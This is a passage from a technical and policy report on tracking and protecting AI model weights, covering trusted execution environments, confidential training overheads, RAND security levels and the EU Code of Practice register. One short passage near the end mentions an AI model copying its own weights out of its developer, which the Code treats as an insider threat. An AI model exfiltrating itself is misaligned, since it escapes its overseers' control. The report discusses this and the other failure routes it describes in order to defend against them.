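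- A trusted third party can keep the count, which Briongos and Soriente say a comprehensive solution requires. They add that such parties are hard to find, and that some of these systems are themselves open to cloning while somebody sets them up.

The obvious trusted party for a frontier developer is its own key service. This works for limiting how many copies a customer runs, but it is less convincing to an outsider who wants to know how many copies the developer has.

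*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists "single-instance enforcement" among the hardware measures against covert large-scale deployment, which is a reasonable use for it. But all these methods count running enclaves or the keys they receive. A plaintext copy of the weights on a drive isn't running, needs no key and leaves no trace in the cache, so even a perfect count of enclaves would not include it.

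### What the confidential inference paper leaves out

The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledges this limit. Its section "Limitation of scope", which contains the warning about insecure backups, restricts the paper to inference. The exclusions include training, fine-tuning on private data and interpretability research, although the paper notes that confidential computing is relevant to all three.

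Within that scope, the paper makes very pessimistic assumptions. The attacker may control every machine in the inference system, including the hosts on which the TEEs run, as well as the storage that holds the encrypted weights. But these assumptions cover only machines and storage associated with the inference system. The drive in the cupboard is not part of that system, so a design could meet every requirement in the paper while the drive remained where it was.

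The paper says that a developer who wants to keep the weights confidential even from its own staff could destroy the unencrypted original once the encrypted version is ready, since a surviving plaintext copy may be easier to steal. If the original were the only stray copy, destroying it would leave none. But the inference servers would return the same evidence whether or not the developer had destroyed it.

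### The case for protecting inference servers anyway

Attestation of inference servers can still help a developer reduce the chance of theft, even though it cannot prove that no other copy of the weights exists. Inference servers offer many of the likely routes to the weights, and attestation can make those routes harder to use.

Inference servers are also hard to isolate because, as RAND notes, frontier models usually have to be available online at all times. Even RAND's SL5 benchmark keeps weights on a network with no outside connection except in production use. A developer can store a backup offline, but a server that answers public queries has to accept input from strangers, often in a building that another company runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the inference service a prime target for attack.

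Suppose a developer has 500 inference servers, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of losing the weights, and one neglected backup with a 5 percent chance. If TEEs reduce the risk for each server by a factor of ten, the yearly chance of losing the weights from at least one server would fall from about 39 percent to about 5 percent, but the risk from the backup would still be 5 percent.

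| Measures taken | Chance of losing the weights in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Delete the backup | 39% |
| Put the servers in TEEs | 10% |
| Both | 5% |

In this example TEEs help far more than deleting the backup, even though each server is already much safer than the backup without them. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the servers fail independently. They run the same software, so a single flaw might expose all of them at once. If every server failed together or not at all, the risk from the whole fleet would be only 0.1 percent a year, and the backup would matter most. Real fleets probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and a developer would have to study its own systems to know which measure to take first.

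RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is a "strategic next step" for securing weights. RAND expected that a correct implementation would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term, but it judged the technology not ready for production in mid-2024. Companies have since begun selling and deploying such systems.

RAND recommends confidential computing at SL4, in addition to the rules on copying at SL2 and SL3. A developer that adopted TEEs for inference but skipped those rules would be following only part of the advice.

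The defence of inference-only attestation is therefore an argument about the risk of theft. It gives an outsider good reason to think that a thief is less likely to get the weights from an inference server, but it gives an outsider who thought there was a 30 percent chance that an unprotected copy exists no reason to lower that estimate.

Even complete custody of a model's weights would not keep all of its abilities secret, because someone can reproduce many of them without copying the weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation).

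## Keeping weights inside trusted hardware from training onward

The engineer with the drive in the cupboard could copy the weights because they existed as a plaintext file before anybody encrypted them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deal with such files for models that need SL4 or SL5 and whose weights even the developer's own staff should not be able to access. The developer can train on ordinary but well-secured machines, encrypt the finished weights for deployment, and immediately destroy the plaintext. Or it can train the model and encrypt the weights inside TEEs, so that there is never a plaintext file. Their paper covers each option in a few sentences and does not provide a design for the second.

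### Destroying the plaintext after training

The first option needs no new hardware and doesn't slow training. The developer finishes the model, encrypts it with a key that only attested servers can obtain, checks that such a server can load and run the encrypted file, and then destroys every plaintext copy. The check has to happen before the plaintext is destroyed, because a mistake in the encryption could otherwise leave the developer without a usable copy.

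Pattern Labs and Anthropic fairly call this option "best-effort", because the destruction has to cover checkpoints, memory snapshots, research variants and whatever is left on old drives. It also can't undo a theft that has already happened, and a thief could have copied the weights at any point during, say, 90 days of training.

It also suits a finished model better than one that is still changing. A developer that releases six fine-tuned versions a year has to decrypt the weights for each one. If it fine-tunes on ordinary machines, each version adds another period of exposure and another set of copies to destroy.

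| | Destroy the plaintext afterwards | Train inside TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Nobody may copy the weights from machines that hold them in plaintext | The hardware and every approved program must work as intended |
| After training | Staff must find and destroy every plaintext copy | The key service must keep refusing unapproved programs |
| Whom an outsider has to trust | The developer's staff and their records | Chip makers, code auditors and whoever can change the key policy |
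| Main cost | Little extra computing, but a long exposure | Slower training and harder debugging |

### The argument by induction

The case for the second option has the form of a mathematical induction. It requires showing that every usable copy of the weights starts either in the protected memory of a TEE running an approved program or encrypted with a key that only such a TEE can obtain, and that no later step can make this false.

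1. A program inside a TEE generates the random initial weights. No other copy exists, so the statement is true at the start.
2. The key service releases keys only to TEEs whose attestation shows an approved program.
3. Approved programs encrypt any weights they export, and the keys follow the same rule. This includes checkpoints, fine-tuned and compressed versions, and transfers to other servers.
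4. Suppose the statement is true after some number of operations. By rule 2, only an approved program inside a TEE can read the weights in the next operation. By rule 3, whatever weights it exports are encrypted. The statement is therefore still true afterwards.

It follows that no plaintext leaves a TEE at any point in pre-training, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or deployment.

The export rule would apply to checkpoints, which *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the American think tank FAI, calls portable copies of the model. The training program would encrypt each checkpoint before it leaves protected memory, and a replacement server would have to pass attestation before it could resume the run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against encrypting too much data with one key, which is more likely to happen with large weights than with most files. AES-GCM, a common encryption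 method, also allows at most about 69 GB per message, so a 14 TB training state would need at least 204 messages.

The argument from two worlds doesn't rule this out, because it concerned evidence about the servers' present state, whereas here the evidence must also cover the past. An outsider would need a signed record of every operation since the weights were randomly initialized, including the hash of the input weights, the measurement of the program, and the hash of the output. If the record of one fine-tuning job is missing, the engineer could have copied the weights during that job.

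A small version of this already exists. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells hosting in TEEs, describes a customer, Workshop Labs, that fine-tunes open models on other companies' sensitive data. Those companies send their data encrypted into the TEE, the fine-tuning happens there, and Tinfoil says the resulting weights "never leave". This is a vendor's account of its own product. The induction also starts differently, because anyone can download the original weights and only the fine-tuned weights are secret.

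### Where the premises can fail

The export rule is probably the hardest to guarantee, because programs must export some things in plaintext. A training program reports its error rate, an inference server returns text, and an interpretability tool produces charts. A faulty or malicious program could leak weights through any of these outputs. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's solution for SL4 and SL5 is to have people specify, audit and sign the code in advance.

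That is difficult for training code, which changes constantly. The ByteDance job mentioned earlier went through 28 runs in ten days. If every run had involved new code, auditors would have had to check almost three versions a day. Approving one bad version could let a plaintext copy out, and withdrawing the approval later wouldn't bring the copy back.

An edited key policy does more damage here than in a system that protects only inference. It could unlock every stored checkpoint and variant whose key still exists, including those from early in the run. The developer can't prevent this by freezing the policy, because each new training program needs approval. Anyone who can approve a program on their own can approve one that outputs the weights. Keeping weights inside trusted hardware therefore still requires trusting the people who can approve code, although that group can be much smaller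 than the group who could otherwise read the weights.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues addresses this danger with a two-person rule. Two people must authorise an operation on weights or their keys, and at least one of them must have the highest level of vetting. The draft suggests enforcing the rule by splitting cryptographic secrets so that neither person can act alone.

Broken hardware undermines the second rule. Someone who extracts a processor's signing key, as researchers did in WireTap and TEE.fail, may be able to obtain the keys to any encrypted checkpoint they have stolen. This could happen years after training, so a developer should destroy the keys to checkpoints it no longer needs. For SL5, RAND recommends employing experts to look for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights, including the confidential computing hardware.

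Somebody could use the developer's code and data to train the model again on ordinary machines without breaking any of the rules. The records from the first run would remain flawless and no weights would have left a TEE, but the second run would produce a plaintext model with about the same abilities. It could even have identical weights if the second run used the same random numbers, data order, software and arrangement of hardware. ByteDance's engineers rely on this kind of exact repetition when they replay a few steps to test new code.

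The repeat would have to start from the beginning. The last stages of training are relatively cheap, but they need the weights from the stage before, which are still inside the TEEs. A secret repeat of pre-training would cost about as much as the original and occupy a large cluster for weeks, so a developer would find it hard to hide from its own staff. (Workshop Labs' models have no such protection, because anybody with the customer's data could repeat the fine-tuning on the public weights.)

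Training an equivalent model takes less computing power as methods improve. In its work on algorithmic insights, RAND estimates that better algorithms roughly triple effective computing power each year. At that rate, matching a model after two years takes about a ninth of the original computing power. A TEE around the weights does not protect these insights, which RAND says exist in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation.

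### How many GPUs one protected group can span

The argument also assumes that a developer can fit the whole training run inside TEEs. On NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 servers, one protected group spans at most eight GPUs. Eight B300s have a little over 2 TB of memory, while the training state of a trillion-parameter model takes up 14 TB. The developer would therefore need at least seven groups to hold it, and a cluster with as many GPUs as Meta's would have 2,048 groups. Newer systems may allow larger groups, since NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation connects GPUs across a whole rack.

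Separate groups can work together if they encrypt the data they exchange. But Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that, in current designs, gradients travelling between servers have to pass through the TEE on each server's CPU. They expect the CPU's encryption to become the main bottleneck.

Verma and Drean (2026) report in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links between them, while the older Hopper GPUs leave the links unencrypted and are isolated as a group instead. Someone who could tap the connections inside a Hopper server might therefore read data in transit, including pieces of the weights.

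Many developers also use more than one kind of chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post by elsiejang1, points out that Amazon's, Google's and NVIDIA's chips have different security designs, and that the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. An accelerator without its own TEE can be attached to the CPU's TEE, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that this "is not airtight", because the data travel to the accelerator unencrypted. If the weights run on such a chip at any step, the induction would be weak at that step.

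### How much slower confidential training is

NVIDIA's figure of 1 to 7.5 percent lower output is for inference, and comes from the company's own tests. Verma and Drean, who work at Tinfoil, measured training as well. They fine-tuned two open models on servers with eight GPUs, with confidential mode on and off:

| Model | GPUs | Method | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200 (Hopper) | Adapters (LoRA) | 32.3% |
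| Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200 (Hopper) | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300 (Blackwell) | Adapters (LoRA) | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300 (Blackwell) | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% |

They ran each setting once, typically for 80 to 100 measured steps, and did no pre-training. Their employer sells confidential hosting, so it has little reason to exaggerate the overhead.

The GPU's calculations run at normal speed because the data in its own memory aren't encrypted. Delays occur when data or commands enter or leave the GPU. The GPU can't read the CPU's protected memory directly, so software encrypts everything into a shared staging area, called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it from there. On a B300, starting one piece of work took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4. Small exchanges between GPUs took 10 to 15 microseconds longer. Hopper had a similar delay despite its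 unencrypted links, so encryption can't be the main cause. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to set-up work in NVIDIA's firmware, which they couldn't inspect.

These delays are mostly fixed, so they matter less when each step involves a lot of calculation. Adapters lose more speed than full fine-tuning because they reduce the calculation but need nearly as much coordination. The fixed delays also help explain why the inference results vary widely. Generating text one token at a time involves little calculation per step. With the popular program vLLM, confidential mode made each token of Kimi K2.6 take 49 to 118 percent longer on eight B300s. With programs adapted to confidential mode, the slowdown could be as low as about 1 percent. NVIDIA's tests used one of these adapted programs.

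Bulk transfers, such as loading weights and checkpoints, also become slower. Moving 250 GB to one B300 would take about 4.5 seconds at the normal speed that Verma and Drean measured. In confidential mode, it would take about 17 seconds by the ordinary method and 23 to 63 seconds by the method that is usually fastest.

Lee and colleagues found far larger slowdowns in training. Each GPU in their tests had its own copy of the model, and the GPUs combined their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs and k exchanges of gradients per training step, each GPU has to perform this many encryptions and decryptions:

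cryptographic operations per step = 4 × k × (n − 1)

For GPT-2 XL, a small language model from 2019, k was 142, which gives 1,704 operations on four GPUs and 3,976 on eight. On four GPUs, training took 8.7 times as long on average across six models, and 42 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Combining the gradients into larger batches reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL to about threefold.

These results probably overstate the slowdown. NVIDIA hadn't released the drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so the team imitated the encryption with its own software. On real Blackwell hardware, Verma and Drean found that large transfers between GPUs ran at 89 percent of their normal speed. GPT-2 XL also processed only one text at a time on each GPU, which left little computation to offset the delays. The formula is still a reason for caution about large clusters, because the number of operations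 grows with the number of GPUs in the ring.

Neither team trained a model across several servers, so it remains uncertain how much confidential computing would slow pre-training at frontier scale. If it cut throughput by 20 percent, a 90-day run would take about 112 days, or the developer would need 25 percent more GPUs to finish on time. A developer might accept that for a model that needs SL5, but would be much less likely to accept the threefold slowdown that Lee and colleagues found even after tuning.

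### Training inside the SL5 Standard's Weight Enclaves

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues puts training, fine-tuning, interpretability research and inference inside "Weight Enclaves" rather than relying on TEEs alone. A Weight Enclave is an isolated network of machines in a single building, not a TEE, despite its name. It sits within a larger network that has no connection to the outside world, where staff and AI models do work that doesn't need direct access to the weights.

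The main rules for a Weight Enclave are:

- Machines run only code that the organisation has tested and signed. Nobody can write and run code interactively there.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave per second.
- Anything too large for that limit travels on encrypted physical media.
- Two Weight Enclaves may not have a direct network connection.
- Accelerators encrypt the traffic between them and can deny the host computer access to their memory.

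The hardware limit guards against failures of the export rule. Even if an approved program contains malicious code, it can send data out only as fast as the equipment allows. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, makes a similar point about network cables, whose physical capacity limits how much data can leave even when security protocols fail.

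A limit like this works only if the model is much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave, and the draft calls for other controls otherwise. To reduce how much has to leave, the draft suggests removing intermediate reasoning from answers and combining results before export. A model inside the enclave could also send out only the plan for an experiment and have less capable models outside run it.

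Developers that train one model in several data centres would have the most trouble with these rules, because they would have to exchange large updates on drives carried between buildings. The draft mentions reinforcement learning with one such exchange a day as a speculative possibility, and leaves open whether encrypted long-distance connections could ever be safe enough to replace the drives. The ban on interactive work would also rule out much of the debugging and research that people do today by loading the weights and experimenting.

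Current chips don't meet the draft's requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, the isolation of GPU memory depends on the CPU's TEE, but the draft requires the accelerator to control it. The draft also requires protection against physical tampering wherever data are in plaintext, including in the computing cores, but commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust the CPU. Features like this take years to reach products, so the draft urges developers to talk to chip makers while new designs are at an early stage.

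The draft's goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5, and without a change of course AI may automate AI research before companies reach it.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's August 2026 design for highly secure inference data centres is also meant for SL5, but it avoids most of these difficulties because it leaves out training. The facility receives a finished model and only runs it. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one direction. Engineers use mathematical proofs to check the most important components and the protocols between parts.

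| | Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft | RAND's inference data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside | Training, fine-tuning, interpretability and inference | Inference |
| When protection starts | At the start of training | When the trained model arrives |
| Software | Can change after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Control over data flow | Hardware limit on the outgoing rate | One-way connections |
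| Readiness | Needs features that current accelerators lack | Buildable now, according to RAND |

Fixed software is much easier to audit than training code that changes every day, and a finished model can run on the same software for a long time. RAND acknowledges that the restrictions make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

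RAND's facility protects only the last steps in the chain that starts with training. If the model comes from an ordinary training cluster, plaintext copies may remain there, and the developer has to rely on destroying them. A developer could instead train in a Weight Enclave and carry the encrypted weights to RAND's facility. This would protect the whole chain, provided that the keys went directly from one protected system to the other.

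### AFTune and PAL*M check computations and properties

Some systems use TEEs to produce evidence about training without keeping the weights inside them. AFTune, which Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, present, is for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a secret model and want to know that it did the work correctly:

1. The provider trains on ordinary accelerators. It divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps.
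2. At the edges of each block, it saves the numbers that enter and leave, and sends the customer their hashes.
3. Afterwards, the customer picks blocks at random. A TEE recalculates them and compares the results with the saved numbers.

If the provider cheated in 5 percent of the blocks, a customer who checked 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The team chose this approach because it considered training large models inside TEEs impractical. That judgment seems too pessimistic for fine-tuning a model that fits on one server, given Verma and Drean's results with a 70-billion-parameter model, but it may still be right for larger models.

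AFTune can show that the provider carried out the agreed training, but the weights are in plaintext on the provider's machines throughout. It also creates more data to protect, because the provider keeps saved values in cloud storage for later checks, including the model's weights and optimizer state at block boundaries.

PAL*M, a framework for large generative models, runs its operations in confidential virtual machines with GPUs. It produces attestations about a model's properties, such as its training dataset. A regulator could use one to check a claim about the training data, but the attestation would still be valid if the developer later exported the weights in plaintext.

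## What standards, laws and developers say about weight copies

A developer can follow rules about where its weights should be even if it can't prove where they all are. The rules that matter most for stray copies address whether the developer has to keep a register of copies, which environments the rules cover, whether the weights stay encrypted in use, when the developer has to delete copies, and whether anyone outside the company checks.

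### RAND's requirements at each security level

The table lists the measures in RAND's 2024 benchmarks that most directly concern weight copies. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Where copies may be | Protection of the weights | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Inside the organisation, with a log of access | Encryption on a best-effort basis | Internal reviews |
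| SL2 | Only on servers, with monitoring of copies across the network | All keys in a key management system, no transport over unencrypted channels | Mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | In centrally managed storage, on devices used only for weights and their security data | Software interfaces that make copying harder | An elite outside team with access to the design and code |
| SL4 | In isolated storage with hardware limits on output | Confidential computing, "when available" | Automated and manual attempts to steal the weights |
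| SL5 | On a completely isolated network, except in production | Keys that nobody can recover | A search for unknown flaws in crucial components |

The threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, so SL2 monitoring only has to find copies that people made carelessly. The threat model for SL3 includes insiders, who might hide a copy. This helps explain why SL3 restricts who can copy the weights.

At SL1, RAND calls for backup and recovery tools for assets other than weights. But a backup tool copies whatever is on the machine, and the rule against keeping weights on local devices only starts at SL2. A company at SL1 may therefore be backing up weights that it doesn't track.

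The words "when available" created a large exception in mid-2024. Companies now sell confidential computing for inference, so a developer aiming for SL4 can hardly use the exception for its inference servers. The exception may still apply to large training clusters, where nobody has published tests of confidential computing.

RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a company's claim to have reached SL3 is its own judgment unless it hires someone to check.

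### RAND's 2026 controls for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) expands that level into a much more detailed framework, with 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. The framework is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. RAND thinks a company could introduce the controls step by step within six to 12 months.

The RAND researchers selected and adapted their 262 controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand controls and enhancements that NIST maintains for US federal systems. The catalogue includes controls on identifying where sensitive information is, protecting backups, and sanitising storage media before disposal or reuse. NIST also publishes procedures for assessing the catalogue's controls, which an auditor could use as a starting point.

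RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 pointed to a related NIST publication, SP 800-171, which requires government contractors to sanitise or destroy media that held sensitive government information before disposing of or reusing them. NIST wrote both documents for data in general, so a developer that applies them to weights first has to decide what counts as weights. If it forgets crash dumps or merged adapters, it can follow every rule and still leave them on a disk.

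Another RAND guide lists encryption and role-based access among its controls for weights in deployment. Both limit who can use a copy, but not how many copies exist.

### The register in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has binding rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models. One rule requires developers to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, describes one way to comply. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk rules.

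The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer that doesn't sign it must still comply with the Act, but can choose another way to do so. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

The chapter's fourth appendix pairs each security objective with a measure for achieving it. The first objective for unreleased weights, which the Code calls parameters, is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". Its measure is "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". The table shows how this and the next four measures would apply to the kinds of copies described in earlier sections.

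| Measure in the Code | A copy it should deal with | A copy it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register of devices and locations | A replica in a second region | A drive that nobody has reported |
| Access management, with alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | A file on a researcher's laptop | A copy made before the alerts existed |
| Encryption in transport and storage, with at least 256-bit security and keys held in a security chip | A drive stolen from a data centre | A file whose thief can also request decryption |
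| Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't persist | A decrypted file left over from debugging | The decrypted weights in that memory |
| Confidential computing "as appropriate" | Weights in the memory of a running server | Weights on any machine where the developer considers it inappropriate |

The register's objective covers copies, but the measure calls for a list of places, which can be complete even if nobody knows how many copies each place holds. If the developer in the earlier example kept all 33 of its checkpoints in one storage system, a single entry might cover them. A literal reading of "all devices", however, would require a separate entry for each of the 7,500 servers in the file system that Meta used for Llama 3. To use the register to delete a model, a developer would also need to record each file and which key opens it.

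The word "stored" also suits disks and tapes better than memory. A training cluster may hold more than a hundred copies in GPU memory, and a register of the snapshots made at every training step would be out of date by the time anyone read it. For these copies, a register would probably be more useful if it listed the machines and the programs approved to run on them instead of the copies.

Signatories must describe their security measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, but the Code doesn't require them to send their internal register. They can replace the register with another measure that achieves the same objective if they justify the change to the Office.

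RAND and the Code both call for a developer to keep track of its copies. RAND's monitoring at SL2 involves searching the network for copies, while the Code's register lists copies that somebody has declared. A developer that did both could compare the two lists. Any copy the search finds that isn't in the register is a stray, and if the search can't find a registered copy, somebody may have moved it.

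### Which environments and models the rules cover

As written, the Code covers nearly every environment in which a developer keeps weights. Signatories commit to protecting a model "along the entire model lifecycle", which, under the Code's recitals, includes development before and after release. The commitment therefore covers training clusters and research machines as well as inference servers. Its scope is similar to RAND's 2024 list of five environments and much broader than RAND's 2026 design for inference data centres. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also covers training and research, but only for developers that aim for the highest security level.

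One exception in the Code lets signatories introduce the security measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. This makes sense because a model starts as random numbers, which are not worth guarding. But if a developer introduces stricter rules two-thirds of the way through training, earlier checkpoints may remain in storage set up under the looser rules. How much this matters depends on how capable the model was at those checkpoints.

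A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing it. The Code doesn't specify how this applies to checkpoints. A half-trained checkpoint may be weaker than the best open model even though the finished model is stronger, so a developer could argue that the checkpoint needs no protection. That argument would be reasonable for an early checkpoint but risky for a late one, because a thief with enough computing power could finish the training.

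The Code requires signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, activations, gradients and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Independent evaluators must have suitable information security protocols, and the developer must take into account the risk that deeper access creates. The Code doesn't require the developer to hand over the weights, and the developer can provide all of this access on its own machines. If an evaluator does receive a copy, the developer's register should also list the evaluator's machines.

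### Encryption in use

RAND recommends trusted execution environments "when available", and a knowledgeable outsider can check whether the technology exists. The Code recommends them "as appropriate", which depends on the developer's judgement about its own systems. A developer that trains on ordinary servers could argue that a 20 percent loss of speed makes confidential computing inappropriate there, and that guards and network isolation achieve the same objective. It would have to make that case to the AI Office, but it would not automatically be in breach.

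The Code's rule about memory may prevent more stray copies than its rule about TEEs. A developer that decrypts weights only into memory that loses its contents without power can't leave plaintext checkpoints in a file system, let the operating system move weights to unencrypted swap, or save an unencrypted crash dump. An ordinary training cluster could already follow this rule by encrypting each checkpoint as it writes it. An administrator could still read the memory while the cluster was running, but no plaintext would remain on the drives after the machines were switched off.

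Many security specialists regard confidential computing as a priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society where progress would most improve AI security. The participants ranked confidential computing fourth in importance. Eighth was a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, similar to a device that RAND recommended in 2024 be developed for SL5. Neither ranked in the top six for cost-effectiveness, and a shared collection of security resources ranked first. The entry for confidential computing covers weights, code and data only while a system runs.

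### Deletion and the end of the duty to protect

The Code requires signatories to protect a model until its weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted. RAND likewise sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download. Deletion is harder to establish because it must cover every copy, so a signatory's ability to show that its duty has ended depends on the quality of its register of copies.

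The Code's security commitment sets no deadline for deletion, so a developer may keep all 33 checkpoints indefinitely if it continues to protect them. The duty to protect them creates a mild incentive to delete, since every extra copy needs encryption, access controls and an entry in the register. But storage and encryption are cheap, and an engineer who might need an old checkpoint next year will usually prefer to keep it.

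The exemption for overtaken models is a third way for the duty to end. Under the Code, Anthropic would have to protect each released model it has promised to preserve only until an open model became more capable. Anthropic would probably go on protecting the older model anyway, but a developer with less interest in its old models might gradually stop protecting their backups. That is acceptable only if the comparison with the open model covers every dangerous ability.

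The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is also voluntary, deals more directly with the end of a model's life. After a public consultation, the government added an end-of-life principle covering the transfer of ownership of a model or its training data and the decommissioning of a model or system. According to TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice*, developers and system operators should securely dispose of training data or a model after transferring or sharing ownership. The government intended the code to feed into a standard from ETSI, a European standards body.

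Rules triggered by a transfer or a shutdown work best when a model has a clear end date, which most stray copies never have. A developer doesn't formally decommission the checkpoint from day 63 of a training run, or the merged adapter that a team stopped using in March. Unless somebody gives such files an expiry date when they are created, they will remain until the storage is full.

### What developers have said publicly

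According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an annual assessment by a large group of researchers, some developers commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. A developer without a public commitment may still have good security, since companies have reasons not to describe their defences in detail. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

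The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with RAND's count of one or two leaks, because LLaMA and Miqu were leaked by people who had received the files legitimately. The absence of confirmed thefts is fairly weak evidence of good security, since a developer may not notice a theft and a state that obtained a frontier model would have strong reason to keep it secret.

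A commitment to stop insiders can mean very different things. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the security of an unnamed AI lab as the basis for a risk analysis, so it isn't evidence about any particular company. The lab has many of the controls that RAND recommends:

- limits on how much data employees' devices can send out
- approval by several people for access to the most sensitive assets
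- a list of the only programs that may run on employees' devices
- restrictions on cloud storage
- central monitoring for unusual activity

These controls are designed to resist unsophisticated insiders and non-state attackers. The lab's threat model excludes sophisticated insiders and states. Excluding sophisticated insiders matters for stray copies because they are the people most likely to make a copy that neither a register nor a network search will find. The Code requires signatories to name insiders in their security goal but doesn't specify how capable those insiders are.

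The lab occasionally gives its AI model access to fairly sensitive internal resources, and that access can grow over time. The Code treats a model that copies its own weights out of the company as a kind of insider threat, and recommends isolating models in virtual machines or similar sandboxes.

Anthropic's 2025 post on confidential inference describes one environment, the inference server, in more detail. A small trusted program called the loader decrypts the weights there. Most of the server's software runs outside the loader and can change frequently. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

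In the same post, Anthropic said that it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines, because the features needed to share encrypted memory with an accelerator were not well established at the time. Anthropic therefore had to trust those providers' staff. It was also considering an extra limit on outgoing data from servers that hold plaintext weights.

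The post is about inference, so it doesn't discuss a register of other copies or how Anthropic deletes them, and readers can't infer the company's practice from that omission. Its statement that weights can be decrypted at the loader and "never released from there" applies only to the copy that reaches the loader, not to any left over from training.

### Who checks

RAND's 2024 benchmarks make external testing mandatory from SL2. At SL3 the outside team should have substantial funding, see the design and the code, and test what an insider could do. At SL4 the company should also have people and programs try to extract the weights. These tests can help find stray copies, because a good team looks for the easiest route to the weights, which may well be a forgotten backup. Finding one shows that the register was incomplete, but the register may still be incomplete if the team finds nothing,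 since it had limited time and could search only the systems it knew about.

The Code is less strict about outside testing. Its objective is independent validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the measure for meeting it is regular external security reviews "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". A large developer with an experienced security team could argue that it doesn't need such a review. If an outside firm does carry one out, the developer has to include any available report in what it sends the AI Office, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The reviewers check whether the developer meets the security goal it set for itself.

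The AI Office receives a Model Report for each model that a signatory puts on the market. The report has to describe the security goal and all the security measures, and explain how far they align with guidance such as RAND's 2024 report. This gives the AI Office a reason to ask about copies, but the timing is not ideal:

| Event | What the AI Office has |
|---|---|
| Training and internal use | A general description of the company's security measures, once the company has submitted its framework |
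| Release | Normally the full Model Report |
| Release, if the company delays the full report | An interim report, which doesn't have to describe the security measures |
| Up to 15 business days after a delayed release | The full Model Report |
| Every six months afterwards, for the company's most capable models | An update, unless an exception applies |

The weights have existed for months in training and research systems by the time the full report arrives. The developer has to update the report only if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety has become materially weaker, so a new backup site would not normally trigger an update.

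California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that includes the cybersecurity practices they have chosen to prevent people inside or outside the company from transferring unreleased weights without authorisation. As *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes, the law also requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, so it applies even to models that are never released to the public.

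Auditors do not yet have a settled method for checking a developer's claims about its weight copies. Participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing assessment and auditing protocols for AI companies seventh in importance, which suggests that they considered the existing ones insufficient. Several of the study's authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security audits to AI developers and could gain from that recommendation. The authors disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs that it had influenced the results.

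## Evidence an outsider could check about the remaining copies

There is no settled method for auditing where a developer's weights are, so an outsider has to combine several kinds of evidence. The outsider might be an auditor hired by the developer, a regulator, or an inspector from a rival country, and each would get a different amount of access. Researchers designed most of the technical methods for other purposes, such as wiping sensors or verifying treaties on AI training, so these methods find some kinds of copies much better than others.

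### Reconciling the register with other records

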